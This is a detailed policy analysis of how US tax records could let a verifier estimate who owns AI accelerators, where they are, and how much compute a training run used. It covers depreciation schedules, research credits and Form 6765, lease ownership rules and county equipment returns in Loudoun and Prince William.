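In January 2025 Amazon cut the useful life of "a subset" of its servers and networking equipment from six years back to five, while Meta raised its estimate to five and a half years for most of its servers and network assets. Amazon attributed its cut to faster technological change, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence and machine learning", in a filing quoted in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. At the end of 2025 Amazon's accounts gave a range of five to six years, according to edgar.tools.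 Meta told investors that its change would reduce its 2025 depreciation expense by about $2.9 billion. The actual reduction was $2.92 billion, which added $2.59 billion to net income, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*.

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that the big cloud companies were overstating their profits by depreciating their computing hardware over too many years. He said they replace it every two to three years, and that using a realistic life would reduce their reported earnings by more than $176 billion over 2026 to 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the hardware over four to six years because they have found that it lasts and stays in use that long. The National Law Review, which reports both positions, adds that a change in estimated life is not fraud or the correction of an error under US accounting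 rules. Each company has to estimate how it will use its own assets, so two companies with identical servers can properly choose different lives.

Much of this argument is about economic life, meaning how long a chip earns enough to justify keeping it. Even if Burry is right that a three-year-old chip is a poor investment, it would still do the same arithmetic as when it was new, and someone training a model secretly might not care that newer chips would do it more cheaply. Physical life, meaning how long the chip keeps working, therefore matters more to a verifier, but neither the $176 billion estimate nor Nvidia's reply measures it directly. The dispute also concerns only published accounts, not the tax deduction.

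A verifier can learn something about a company's plans from a change in its estimate of how long it will use its servers. If Amazon expects to use some servers for a year less, it may replace them sooner, and the retired hardware could reach the market sooner too. The verifier might reasonably ask to see disposal records for those years. But Amazon's filing doesn't identify the servers, and changing the estimate doesn't itself change how many chips the company has.

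The size of the effect also depends on the age of the fleet, because a company that lengthens a useful life spreads the remaining value over the remaining years. Suppose the $300,000 server from the first section has a five-year life, which the company extends to five and a half. If the server is one year old, $240,000 is left and the annual expense falls 11%, from $60,000 to about $53,000. If it is four years old, $60,000 is left to spread over a year and a half, and the annual expense falls by a third, to $40,000. A large drop in depreciation relative to the cost of the fleet therefore suggests that much of the equipment is old, but only weakly, because companies publish only the total and many different mixtures of ages could produce it.

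### What would tax data add to outside estimates?

Epoch AI already estimates who owns the world's accelerators without using tax returns. It starts with chipmakers' sales and divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates, capital spending and evidence about particular data centres. Of the 20.2 million chips in its count, 4.5 million have no named owner. Koopmanschap and Barten split these into 1.12 million with Chinese owners and 3.36 million with a mixture of smaller and unknown owners.

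Ownership of the known computing power is very concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the total.

Epoch AI has also made fast progress on locating the chips. The 15% figure for identified facilities dates from November 2025 and refers to computing power, although Koopmanschap and Barten apply it to the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* had found 13 large US sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. By September 2026, its *AI data centers* put coverage at 44% across 86 sites, and by 3 December the estimate was 46%, with a 90%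 confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Despite this wide range, outsiders now seem to know where nearly half of the world's AI computing power is, about three times the share of a year earlier.

For the five largest owners, tax totals would add little, because their spending is already public and a single figure on a depreciation form is less informative than Epoch AI's mixture of sources. The invoices behind the form would help more, especially for chips that the owner designed. Epoch AI is least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips, for which it relies on indirect evidence and limited analyst coverage, and its sales data leave out several others, including Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA. Analysts now have to infer Trainium numbers that could be read quickly from Amazon's purchase records.

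The larger gain would be among the 3.36 million chips with other owners. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes these owners as smaller AI-focused cloud companies, businesses that buy their own hardware, government-backed projects outside the US and research laboratories. Even at $10,000 each, which is cheap for a data centre accelerator, the chips would have cost $34 billion, so they ought to be in a lot of companies' books. Many of these companies publish no accounts, but they generally file tax returns, even if they make no profit. A tax office could list the taxpayers with unusually large equipment deductions and ask them for invoices, which no outside researcher can do. This would work only for owners within the tax office's jurisdiction, and a large part of the 3.36 million chips may well be outside the US.

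Tax records could also correct the dates in Epoch AI's chip counts. Epoch AI mostly counts a chip when the chipmaker books the sale, but the first buyer may be a company that assembles servers for somebody else, and assembly, delivery and installation can then take weeks or months. Tax records would show when the final owner placed the equipment in service, which is later and closer to the date a verifier wants. When a company sells old hardware, its records would also show some of the retirements that Epoch AI leaves out.

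Smuggled chips would distort both kinds of estimate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The first buyer's purchase records for these chips may be genuine, but a verifier who relied on them would credit the chips to a company that no longer has them.

Filing delays also make tax data less useful here. When Epoch AI revised its facility coverage in the first week of December 2026, the newest annual returns from most large US companies covered 2025. Epoch AI estimates that new computing capacity doubles every nine months, so the chips a company had bought since the end of 2025 could easily have more computing power than all its older ones.

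## Do any tax rules ask how the computers were used?

An exact count of a company's accelerators would not show what they computed. Ordinary depreciation rules don't show this either, because their only condition on use is that the asset serves a business or produces income, and both training and inference meet that condition.

A few federal rules go further, covering logs of computer use, depreciation based on hours run, a credit for computers rented for research, and the division of costs between research and other activities. Apart from a proposed 20% AI-use test, these rules are probably the closest US tax law comes to addressing the verifier's question of whether a large training run took place.

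### Logs of computer use

In 1984 Congress made computers "listed property" under section 280F of the tax code, along with cars and entertainment equipment. It wanted to stop people from claiming fast write-offs for things they used mostly for personal purposes, and a home computer could cost thousands of dollars at the time. Owners who used a computer for business half the time or less had to depreciate it more slowly.

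To prove business use, an owner had to show the date, duration and business purpose of each use, and the total use for the year. If the rule had applied to the 10,000 accelerators in the first section's example, the owner's log might have had an entry such as "1 March to 29 May, 21.6 million accelerator-hours, training a language model". A verifier who knew the chips' peak speed and assumed 40% utilisation could calculate the total of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP from that entry.

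Section 280F generally exempted data centres because it left out any computer used exclusively at a regular business establishment and owned or leased by whoever ran the establishment. The requirement to keep a log therefore applied to a laptop that an employee took home at night, but not to a mainframe in the office.

The Treasury's regulations also let an owner keep a log for only part of the year and extrapolate from it, as long as that part was typical. A log for January to March would miss a training run that started in April. The tax depended only on the split between business and private use, so the owner did not have to separate one business use from another.

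Congress gradually relaxed these record-keeping rules. The 1984 law required people to keep records at the time of use, but Congress repealed that requirement within a year after protests, largely about cars. It removed mobile phones from the list in 2010, and the 2017 tax law removed computers placed in service after that year. By then computers were cheap and nearly every business had them, so the paperwork was probably more than the abuse justified. Restoring the rule for computers would help a verifier only if Congress also dropped the exemption for business premises.

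### Depreciation by the accelerator-hour

Section 168(f)(1) lets a company take an asset out of the normal depreciation system and write it off by units of production, or by another method that isn't expressed in years. The units-of-production method suits equipment that wears out with use, such as mining machinery. For accelerators, the natural unit would be the accelerator-hour, meaning one chip running for one hour.

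The second section used the example of a company buying 10,000 accelerators for $375 million. If the company expects each chip to run for 30,000 hours, or about three and a half years of continuous use, and to be worth nothing afterwards, the fleet would provide 300 million accelerator-hours at $1.25 each. A 90-day run on all the chips would use 21.6 million accelerator-hours and produce a deduction of $27 million.

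The company would report its total accelerator-hours for the year, including any work for customers. If the chips ran for 75 million accelerator-hours, the deduction would be $93.75 million regardless of what they were used for. A verifier could divide the deduction by the hourly rate to recover the hours, then calculate a ceiling on the computing done. At the first section's peak speed and 40% utilisation, each accelerator-hour provides 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP, so the year's total would be 1.08 × 10^26, just above California's threshold. A company that reported 5 million hours could have done only about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. This limit would be far tighter than one based on the purchase price, because the running time would be recorded rather than assumed.

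Very few companies would choose this method, because equipment outside the normal system can't get bonus depreciation. If the servers started up in September 2025 and ran for 25 million accelerator-hours by the end of December, the company could deduct $31.25 million for 2025, which would save $6.6 million in tax. The immediate write-off would save $78.75 million. The company would recover the $72 million difference over the following years, but it couldn't use that money in the meantime and would have to meter its chips for the IRS.

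Even a company that declined the bonus could use the ordinary five-year schedule, which requires no meter readings. The IRS might also object that accelerators lose value mainly because better ones come out, not because of the hours they have run.

### The credit for rented computers

The research credit under section 41 depends much more directly on what a computer was used for. Companies earn it by increasing their research spending in the United States, and the eligible costs are mainly wages, supplies and payments to outside researchers. The statute, as reproduced in OpenJurist's *26 USC 41*, also includes any amount paid "to another person for the right to use computers" in qualified research.

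The research credit Congress created in 1981 originally covered rent for any personal property used in research. Congress limited this to computers in 1986, when they were large and expensive, to help small businesses that couldn't afford their own, according to The Tax Adviser's *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot*. A 1989 regulation, reproduced in the IRS's *§1.41-2. Qualified research expenses*, set three conditions that still apply: someone else must own and operate the computer, it must be off the company's premises, and the company must not be its primary user.

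These conditions suited time-sharing, in which many customers used terminals connected to one mainframe, but they fit modern training runs badly. Large runs tend to occupy thousands of linked accelerators for weeks, and a developer often reserves a whole cluster. The developer would then seem to be the primary user, in which case none of the rent qualifies.

The rule does not define "primary user" or, for this purpose, "computer". The Tax Adviser suggests that more than half of the use might be a reasonable test, but asks how a cloud customer could find out whether it had met it. The provider's customer logs might show this. The result also depends on the hardware and period over which the customer's share is measured. A developer that uses every chip in a cluster for 90 days has used about a quarter of that cluster's capacity for the year, and a much smaller share of the capacity of the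 provider's whole network.

Suppose a US developer pays $1 billion for training compute that meets the other tests for qualified research. It reports the cost on Form 6765, where column 55 is for computer rental and column 56 for contract research. The likely entries vary widely with the arrangement:

| How the developer gets its compute | Column 55 | Column 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Rents cloud machines that others use more than it does | $1 billion | $0 |
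| Rents a cluster reserved for it all year | $0 | $0 |
| Rents shared machines, and earns $400 million renting out nearly identical ones | $600 million | $0 |
| Pays another company to train the model, whether or not it succeeds | $0 | $650 million |
| Spends the $1 billion on its own chips | $0 | $0 |

The third row follows from a rule that companies must subtract what they receive for the use of "substantially identical property". The fourth is based on the general 65% limit on contract research and the assumption that the developer has a right to the results. A verifier who saw a zero in column 55 couldn't tell whether the company had rented no computers or had rented a very large cluster for its sole use.

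Whether rent meets the primary-user condition can make a large difference to a developer's tax credit. Under the simplified version of the credit, a company gets 14% of its qualifying research spending above half of its average for the previous three years, and most companies accept a 21% reduction in the credit to keep their full deductions. If the developer also has $300 million of research wages and averaged $600 million of research spending in earlier years, it gets no credit for the wages alone, but about $110 million if the $1 billion of rent also qualifies. Developers therefore have a good reason to tell the IRS that they used rented compute for research, and to keep evidence of it.

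That evidence has to show that the company was trying to resolve a technical uncertainty through experiments. Under a regulation in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, the use of computers "does not itself establish that qualified research has been undertaken". An examiner could ask for experiment plans, test results and cloud bills, which together might describe a training run quite well.

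### What goes on Form 6765

Until recently, the form gave only company-wide totals for each type of cost. A new part, Section G, breaks them down by "business component", meaning a product, process, piece of software, technique, formula or invention that the company sells, licenses or uses. In October 2025, the IRS announced that Section G would be optional for tax year 2025 and mandatory from tax year 2026, so companies that use the calendar year will first have to file it in 2027 (IRS, 2025).

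The exceptions would rarely matter for frontier AI. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025) exempt qualified small businesses that take the credit against payroll tax. They also exempt companies with no more than $1.5 million of qualifying research spending and $50 million of average annual receipts, if they claim the credit on an original return. But the credit is voluntary, and a company that doesn't claim it has nothing to report in Section G.

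A company must list its components in order of research spending until it has covered at least 80% of the total, or has listed 50. It can combine the rest in one row. Suppose the developer with $1 billion of qualifying rent and $300 million of wages has a flagship model, a coding model and 40 smaller projects:

| Component | Wages (column 53) | Computer rental (column 55) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
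| Flagship model | $150 million | $700 million | $850 million |
| Coding model | $60 million | $200 million | $260 million |
| Aggregate Business Components | $90 million | $100 million | $190 million |

The two named models account for 85% of the $1.3 billion, so the developer doesn't have to list any more. It could enter a code such as "BC-017" instead of a model's name, as long as the code matches its own records. It would classify each model as software, probably in the category for software that isn't for internal administration. It would also give the total number of components, here 42, elsewhere on the form.

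The first row would be the most useful line in the federal return for a verifier, because it would connect $700 million of rented computing to something close to a named model. At an assumed price of $2.50 per accelerator-hour, that sum would pay for 280 million accelerator-hours, enough for about 4 × 10^26 FLOP with the chips from the first section's example.

The last row could still include a regulated model. At the same price, a project that used $20 million of the remaining $100 million would have had 8 million accelerator-hours, or 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the European threshold, but the project would be one of 40 that the form doesn't name.

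Many large companies can avoid most of the list. An IRS directive lets companies base their claim on the research expense in their audited accounts if they have at least $10 million of assets, prepare those accounts under US accounting rules and meet some other conditions. They enter the resulting amount in Section G as a single row called "ASC 730 Directive", after the accounting standard for research costs. If that row covers at least 80% of their qualifying research spending, they don't have to list any components. The companies best able to pay for a frontier training run may therefore name none of their models.

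### Why a component is not a training run

Even a full list of components would rarely show how many training runs a developer carried out. A developer could report the same component and the same rent whether it trained its flagship model once or abandoned two attempts and finished a third. A single run could also be spread across several components. If the run produced a base model that the company then adapted for a chatbot, a coding tool and a search engine, the company could reasonably treat these as three components and divide the cost of the run among them.

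Components have one advantage for checking California's threshold. A component that covers all versions of a model might include the cost of the later fine-tuning that the state counts. But the form groups these costs by tax year, so a run from November to January would be split between two returns, with no dates to show that the two amounts belonged together.

Column 55 also measures rent, not computation, so someone would have to read the cloud bills to find the chip model and the hours used.

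### What owned chips leave behind

Developers that buy their accelerators have nothing to enter in column 55, because the statute covers only payments to another person. They can't enter the chips as supplies either, because section 41 excludes depreciable property from supplies. The largest owners could train their biggest models entirely on their own hardware and report only the salaries of the staff involved.

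Claims for the credit may contain a small record of electricity use. Utility bills are normally overhead, which doesn't qualify. However, the 1989 regulation lets a company count electricity for high-energy equipment as a supply if it can show that the special character of the research required extraordinary extra spending. The regulation's examples are laser and nuclear research, but a company could try to make the same argument about training.

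The 10,000 accelerators in the example need about 10 megawatts, so a 90-day run would use 21.6 million kilowatt-hours. At an assumed price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $1.5 million, which the company would add to its other supplies in column 54. The workpapers would be more informative than the form because the company would have to show in them how much electricity the research used.

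### Dividing a cluster between research and customers

The rules on deducting research costs do cover owned chips. The 2017 tax law changed section 174 so that, from 2022, companies could no longer deduct research costs at once and had to spread them over five years for work in the United States and 15 years for work abroad. It therefore mattered much more which costs counted as research.

Under the IRS's *Guidance on Amortization of Specified Research or Experimental Expenditures under Section 174* (2023), usually called Notice 2023-63, research expenditures include depreciation on any property used to perform research or directly support it. If the property also has other uses, the company must divide the depreciation in a way that reflects cause and effect, or some other reasonable link between the cost and the research, and must use the same method consistently.

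Suppose a company had $75 million of depreciation on a US cluster in 2023. The cluster ran for 75 million accelerator-hours, 30 million developing models and 45 million serving customers. If the company splits the depreciation by hours, 40% of it, or $30 million, is a research cost. The company could deduct the other $45 million in 2023, but only $3 million of the research share, because research costs had to be deducted over five years, starting halfway through the first.

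This calculation would be very useful to a verifier because it gives an upper limit on the company's total compute for the year, even though the records might not show whether the company did one large run or hundreds of small ones. With the chips from the first section's example, 30 million accelerator-hours provide at most 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, so the company could have crossed the European threshold that year but not the Californian one.

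However, the notice doesn't require companies to split depreciation by machine-hours. It gives the example of a chemical manufacturer whose engineers spend 20% of their time on a research project. The manufacturer treats 20% of the depreciation on the engineers' computers as a research cost, even though the computers may have been doing something else. If the AI company's cluster team spent 80% of its time helping researchers, a split by staff time would make $60 million of the depreciation a research cost, twice the figure from accelerator-hours. The IRS might well prefer machine-hours for a cluster that runs day and night.

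Research is also a wider category than training. It could include failed experiments, tests of unfinished models and the use of one model to generate training data for another. For software that a company sells or licenses, the notice excludes customer support and making finished software available by remote access, which seems to describe inference. But it counts upgrades that add new functions or make software materially faster, so work on a model already on sale may or may not count as research.

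### How much of this survived the 2025 law

In July 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research through a new section, 174A, and left foreign research on the 15-year schedule. According to the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2025-28* (2025), section 174A still treats depreciation on research equipment as a research cost. The document also lets companies rely on Notice 2023-63 for domestic spending before 2025. The notice interprets the old section 174, so companies that use its method for later domestic spending probably do so by analogy.

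The rule still applies, but it has lost most of its effect on domestic research. If the company had the same $75 million of depreciation in 2025, it could deduct all of it that year whether it classified 40% of it as research or none. That gives the company little reason to measure the split carefully and an examiner little reason to check it.

The split between research and serving customers matters as much as before when the research is done abroad. If the research had taken place in another country, the company could deduct only $1 million of the $30 million research share in the first year. Its tax for that year would be about $6 million higher than if it treated the whole cluster as serving customers. A company in this position has an incentive to understate the research share, and the IRS has a reason to ask for usage records.

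It may also have to argue about where the research happened. Under Notice 2023-63, the location depends on where the research activities are performed. That is clear enough for a chemist in a laboratory, but the notice doesn't address a team in California that trains a model on servers in Norway, or a team in London that uses servers in Texas.

Domestic companies can still choose to spread their research costs over at least 60 months, which might suit a developer that has no profits to deduct them from. The write-off then begins in the month when the company first benefits from the research. The main US accountants' body asked the IRS in February 2026 to let companies make this choice project by project, according to WICPA's *AICPA seeks guidance on Sec. 174A(c) capitalization, amortization of R&E* (2026). If the IRS agreed, a developer using the option might keep a separate account for each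 model, showing the model's share of the cluster's depreciation and a write-off date close to its release. This would be closer to a compute record for a single model than anything in the current rules, but only some developers would have one.

The division between research and other costs isn't always final. A company that put costs in the wrong category can often change its accounting method with the IRS's automatic consent. KPMG's *Updated automatic accounting method change procedures to reflect OBBBA amendments* (2026) reports that the IRS updated these procedures in September 2026 for both domestic and foreign research. A verifier who relied on the original return might be using a split the company had since revised.

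The return of full bonus depreciation causes a more basic problem, because a company can split depreciation between research and other uses only in years when it has some to deduct. If it deducts the whole $375 million for its servers in 2025, any split would reflect only how it used them between September and December. Suppose it spent those months serving customers and began a 90-day training run in January 2026. None of the 2025 depreciation would count as research, and none would be left for 2026. The run would appear only in costs that recur each year, such as the $1.5 million of electricity it used.

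## Whose books are the chips in, and where are they?

OpenAI and Anthropic have trained many of their models on chips owned by cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A developer that rents chips doesn't depreciate them, so it could do a very large training run in a year when its tax return shows hardly any hardware. The chips would instead be on the return of their tax owner, the party that the law treats as owning them and allows to depreciate them.

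To connect a cluster to a model, a verifier has to know who owns the chips for tax purposes, who uses them and where they are. Federal returns mostly help identify the owner. Local tax returns, where they exist, are much better for identifying the location.

### How tax law picks the owner

The owner for tax purposes can be someone other than the party with legal title. Courts look at who has the benefits and burdens of ownership, and no single factor is decisive. The benefits include income from the equipment and any profit from selling it. The burdens include paying for repairs and property tax, and losing money if the equipment breaks or falls in value.

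In the leading Supreme Court case, which FindLaw reproduces, a company called Frank Lyon took title to a bank's new headquarters during construction and leased it back to the bank. In 1978 the Court accepted Frank Lyon as the owner, largely because the company had put its own money at risk in a deal with real business reasons. The IRS reached the opposite conclusion about a company whose subsidiaries had bought transponders on a satellite and leased them back. It refused to let the company depreciate them because the company "did not possess the benefits and burdens of ownership".

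Who counts as the tax owner of leased accelerators depends largely on who gains or loses from their value when the lease ends. If the developer can then buy them for a dollar, it has in effect bought them on credit, and the IRS would normally treat it as the tax owner from the start. Revenue Procedure 2001-28 sets guidelines for companies that want the IRS to confirm in advance that a debt-financed lease is genuine. Under these guidelines, the leasing company must expect the equipment to be worth at least 20% of its original cost and have at least 20% of its useful life left when the lease ends, and the user can't have an option to buy it for less than its market value.

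Suppose a leasing company buys the 10,000 accelerators from the earlier example for $375 million. To meet the guideline, it would have to expect them to be worth at least $75 million when the lease ends. If the chips last six years, a five-year lease would leave 17% of their life and miss the guideline, whereas a four-year lease would leave a third. A lease that misses the guideline isn't automatically a sale, but a year's difference in the term could help determine which company reports the chips on its tax return.

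According to The Tax Adviser, if a lease is genuine, the leasing company reports rent as income and the user deducts it as an expense. If the lease is really a sale, the user treats the whole price as its tax basis and depreciates the equipment.

Companies often choose the terms with this in mind. An immediate deduction is worth much less to a developer with losses than to a profitable leasing company, which can use it and charge the developer lower rent. PwC's *Integrated tax strategy across the data center ecosystem* (2026) lists "tax ownership structuring to increase depreciation benefits" among its planning considerations for data centres. Bonus depreciation therefore tends to move chips out of the tax records of loss-making AI developers, which are among the companies a verifier most wants to check.

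### Four ways to get the same chips

| Arrangement | Who depreciates the chips | What the developer records |
|---|---|---|
| The developer buys them | The developer | The purchase, in its asset register and on Form 4562 |
| The developer rents from a cloud provider | The cloud provider | A service fee |
| A special-purpose company buys and leases them | The special-purpose company, if the lease is genuine | Rent |
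| A joint venture buys them | The joint venture | Its share of the venture's profit or loss, and any fees it pays |

Verification is easiest when a developer such as Google or Meta trains on chips it owns, because one company then has the invoices, the asset register and the logs of what the chips did.

When a developer rents from a cloud provider, the record is split between the two companies. The provider's asset register might list 100,000 accelerators without showing that one customer used 40,000 of them from March to May. The developer's bill might list the type of chip and the hours, but probably not the particular machines or the building. There may also be more than one provider in the chain. Microsoft has rented capacity from CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company, so the chips used for a Microsoft customer's training run could be on CoreWeave's tax return.

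Federal rules published in January 2025 confirm that cloud customers are not leasing the hardware. The Federal Register describes a cloud transaction as one that gives a person on-demand network access to computer hardware, digital content or similar resources. An earlier proposal would have made companies classify each transaction as a lease or a service. The final rules treat them all as services, according to The Tax Adviser. Grant Thornton's *IRS provides important clarity for cloud transactions* reports that the IRS could not identify any cloud transaction that would properly count as a lease.

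These rules cover only the international parts of the tax code, although the IRS has asked for comments on extending them to the rest, according to RSM's *Digital content and cloud transactions regulations issued*. Treating a cloud transaction as a lease instead of a service wouldn't change who depreciates the hardware, because the owner of leased equipment depreciates it too. The main drawback of service treatment for a verifier is that a service contract, unlike an equipment lease, doesn't have to identify any equipment.

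A related proposal could produce a rough record of where equipment is located. According to RSM, it would divide a provider's cloud income between the US and other countries using a formula based on research, staff and tangible-asset expenses. The provider would have to work out how much of its equipment expense belonged to the US and how much to other countries, but it wouldn't have to name specific sites.

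xAI, the developer of Grok, has obtained chips through a special-purpose company, which exists only to own particular assets and owe the debt that paid for them. In January 2026 the investment firm Apollo announced that its funds had led a $3.5 billion financing for Valor Compute Infrastructure, a partnership run by another investment firm. The partnership was buying $5.4 billion of computing equipment, including Nvidia GB200 chips, and leasing it to an xAI subsidiary. Nvidia was also an investor, so it helped pay for its own chips.

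$5.4 billion would buy roughly 86,000 chips at about $63,000 each, including servers and network, which is the third section's estimate for a slightly newer model. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, they could do about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, or 13 times California's threshold. If the lease is genuine for tax purposes, xAI would depreciate none of them. Bloomberg reported in October 2025, when the parties were still arranging the deal, that xAI would rent the chips for five years. A lease of that length would not meet the IRS guideline if the chips last six years.

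However, this arrangement leaves more outside evidence than a cash purchase. Lenders want to know what they could seize if the borrower stopped paying, so they are likely to ask for lists of the equipment and may send someone to inspect it. They also normally file a public notice of their claim with a state office, although the notice may describe the collateral only as "all equipment".

A joint venture is usually a partnership for tax purposes. It files its own return, including Form 4562, and sends each partner a statement of its share of income and deductions. If a venture deducted $375 million for servers, the statement for a partner with a 20% share would list a $75 million deduction without describing the servers. The IRS gets copies of the statements, so it can trace the deduction back to the venture.

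A venture that owns a data centre may own only part of what a training run needs. In October 2025, Meta and funds managed by Blue Owl, an investment firm, formed a venture to own Meta's Hyperion data centre campus in Louisiana. The funds hold 80% and Meta 20%, and Meta leases the buildings for an initial four years. The venture's $27 billion budget covers buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network infrastructure. The servers presumably belong to Meta, so a verifier who read only the venture's tax return might find no record of them.

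The same chips are easier to count twice in published accounts than in tax records. Under US accounting rules, a company that leases equipment for more than a year generally records its right to use the equipment as an asset, while the lessor may still record the equipment itself. Tax law aims to give each chip one owner, but this works only if both parties interpret their contract the same way.

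### Owners outside the income tax

Federal agencies file no income tax return for their supercomputers, and state universities generally file none for their ordinary research. Private universities and charities file Form 990, an annual information return that is public, unlike a company's depreciation form. It usually includes the total cost of their equipment, but that total combines computers with microscopes and laboratory freezers.

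Public and charitable owners probably hold a small part of frontier compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) reports that companies' share of the computing power of known AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. Governments and universities held most of the rest. In Epoch AI's later chip count, smaller or unknown owners hold 17% of the world total. That group also includes many ordinary cloud companies, so the public and charitable share should be well below 17%. Chinese owners, some of them state-backed, hold a further 6%.

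If a university leases chips from a taxable company, that company may still depreciate them. The owner of equipment leased to tax-exempt bodies normally has to use the slower depreciation system, but the law makes an exception for computers leased for five years or less. Tax-exempt investors can also be partners in a venture that owns computers. The IRS has examined a case in which a partnership with an effectively tax-exempt partner took part in "lease stripping" deals involving leased mainframes. Such deals typically send the rental income to a party that pays no tax and leave the deductions with one that does. An examiner would have to follow several companies' paperwork to work out who owned the machines.

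PwC notes that pension funds and sovereign wealth funds provide much of the money behind data centre investment funds. Real estate investment trusts also commonly own data centres. They pay little income tax because they can deduct the dividends they pay to shareholders, but they still file returns and claim depreciation. These trusts mostly own the buildings, and their tenants bring the chips.

A foreign company with chips abroad and no US business does not have to file a US tax return. If a US company controls it, the parent has to file an information form with the subsidiary's balance sheet, which combines buildings and other depreciable assets on one line. Until the 2025 tax law changed the calculation, many US parents also had to report the average depreciated value of each foreign subsidiary's equipment, which was a slightly better clue to its chip holdings. A verifier would need foreign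 tax records to learn more.

### An equipment return in Loudoun County

Many US counties and cities tax business equipment as well as land and buildings. The tax applies to equipment in a particular place, so the owner has to declare what is there. Virginia has more than 660 data centres, most of them in Loudoun and Prince William counties near Washington, according to WYDaily (2025).

By 1 March each year, businesses in Loudoun County must declare all the equipment they had there on 1 January. The county's *Business Tangible Personal Property Registration* tells them to attach a list of their assets with the purchase date, description and original cost of each. In the county's towns, they must fill in a separate form for each location and give a street address, not a post office box.

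Computers in data centres have their own class. Since 2026, owners have had to report the total capitalised cost of this equipment for each of the last six years of purchases, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun Business Tax Assessment Schedule Changes Effective Jan. 1*. The cost includes shipping, installation and sales tax. This gives a verifier the unadjusted basis they want, sorted by year. Unlike the federal total, the class should leave out generators and cooling units.

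The county then multiplies the cost by a percentage that falls with age. DMA's *Virginia Loudoun County property tax updates* gives the percentages, and the rate is $4.15 per $100 of assessed value, which the county plans to keep through 2027, according to Blue Ridge Leader. If the owner of the $375 million of servers had installed them in Loudoun in 2025, and the rate and percentages never changed, its tax would be:

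| Tax year | Share of cost assessed | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 60% | $9.3 million |
| 2027 | 45% | $7.0 million |
| 2028 | 30% | $4.7 million |
| 2029 | 15% | $2.3 million |
| 2030 | 10% | $1.6 million |
| 2031 and later | 5% | $0.8 million a year |

The last row shows why the Loudoun return is better than the federal one for tracking old chips. The tax applies even to equipment that the owner has fully depreciated or expensed federally, according to the Town of Middleburg's *Business Tangible Personal Property Tax*. Leaving these servers on the list after scrapping them would cost the owner about $778,000 a year in Loudoun tax but nothing in federal tax. The owner therefore has a good reason to remove scrapped servers from the list, but it has a similar reason to omit servers that are still there.

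The county return also arrives earlier than the federal one. The owner of servers that started up in September 2025 would declare them to the county by March 2026, but might not file the federal return until October. The advantage is smaller for servers that arrive just after the cut-off. If a company installed accelerators in mid-January 2026 and used them for a 90-day run, it would first have to declare them to the county in March 2027, almost a year after the run ended.

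Loudoun's rules on leased equipment help connect the chips' owner to their user. A business that leases equipment must declare it and give the lessor's name and address and the terms of the lease. Neighbouring Fairfax County explains that state law requires this of lessees and that leasing firms must also file their own returns. The owner generally owes the tax, and Arlington County's *Business Tangible Personal Property Taxes* says this applies even if a private agreement makes the lessee pay. If a special-purpose company leased chips to a developer in Loudoun, the county should receive two declarations about the same equipment, from parties with different interests. A cloud customer wouldn't normally have to declare the machines it uses, because it buys a service and doesn't lease them.

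Prince William County's tax filings could link the local record to the federal one. The county's *Return of Business Tangible Personal Property* (2024) has a schedule for computers, including those in data centres, with the cost for each year of purchase and a space for the business's location. For 2026, Prince William County (2026) also asks for an itemised list and a copy of the federal Form 4562. An assessor could then see if a company had declared $50 million of new equipment in the county and $500 million on its federal form. The difference could be innocent, since the federal form covers the whole country, but the assessor could ask where the rest was.

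These returns still don't record the number of accelerators. A $375 million entry could cover AI servers, ordinary processors or storage, and many data centres in northern Virginia do general cloud work. The description on the asset list might show which equipment the entry covers, but "server" would be acceptable for tax purposes. Power data would help show which sites are too small for a large AI cluster. Fairfax County's *Data Center Survey* asks operators about their critical load, the electrical load a site must keep supplied, so that the county can study how power affects rents.

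Data centres were expected to bring Loudoun $1.3 billion in tax revenue in 2026 (Sowers, 2026, *Virginia pushes back on data centers*), including tax on buildings as well as computers. Data centres account for 45% of local taxes in the county's 2027 budget, according to slides from a civic group (Loudoun Coalition, 2026, *FY 2027 Budget Overview*). Because Loudoun depends so heavily on this industry, it has good reason to check the industry's tax returns. The county's commissioner of the revenue can audit any filing, and can estimate the value of equipment if the owner doesn't file a complete return.

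Prince William County's *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025) gives the clearest public figure for computers alone. Of the $293.7 million the county received from data centres in tax year 2024, $123.9 million came from their computer equipment and peripherals.

Revenue figures like these are a poor guide to compute, so a verifier would need the tax returns themselves. New equipment is taxed much more heavily than old equipment. In Loudoun, a tax bill of $778,000 could come from $31 million of servers bought last year or $375 million of servers more than five years old.

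### What Virginia learns from not taxing servers

Virginia lets qualifying data centre operators and their tenants buy computer equipment without paying sales tax. To qualify, an operator signs an agreement with the state's economic development agency that sets minimum levels of investment and new jobs. It must then report its investment, jobs, wages, exempt purchases and tax savings to the agency each year. The exemption also covers replacements and upgrades, so these reports can show how much an operator spends on its sites long after they open.

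The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) adds up these figures:

| | Fiscal year 2024 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operators claiming the exemption | 48 | 56 |
| Exempt equipment and software | $21.7 billion | $33.2 billion |
| Tax savings | $1.3 billion | $1.9 billion |

The 2025 savings were 5.9% of the exempt purchases. That is close to the 6% sales tax in northern Virginia and above the 5.3% rate in most of the state, which fits with most of the equipment going to the northern counties.

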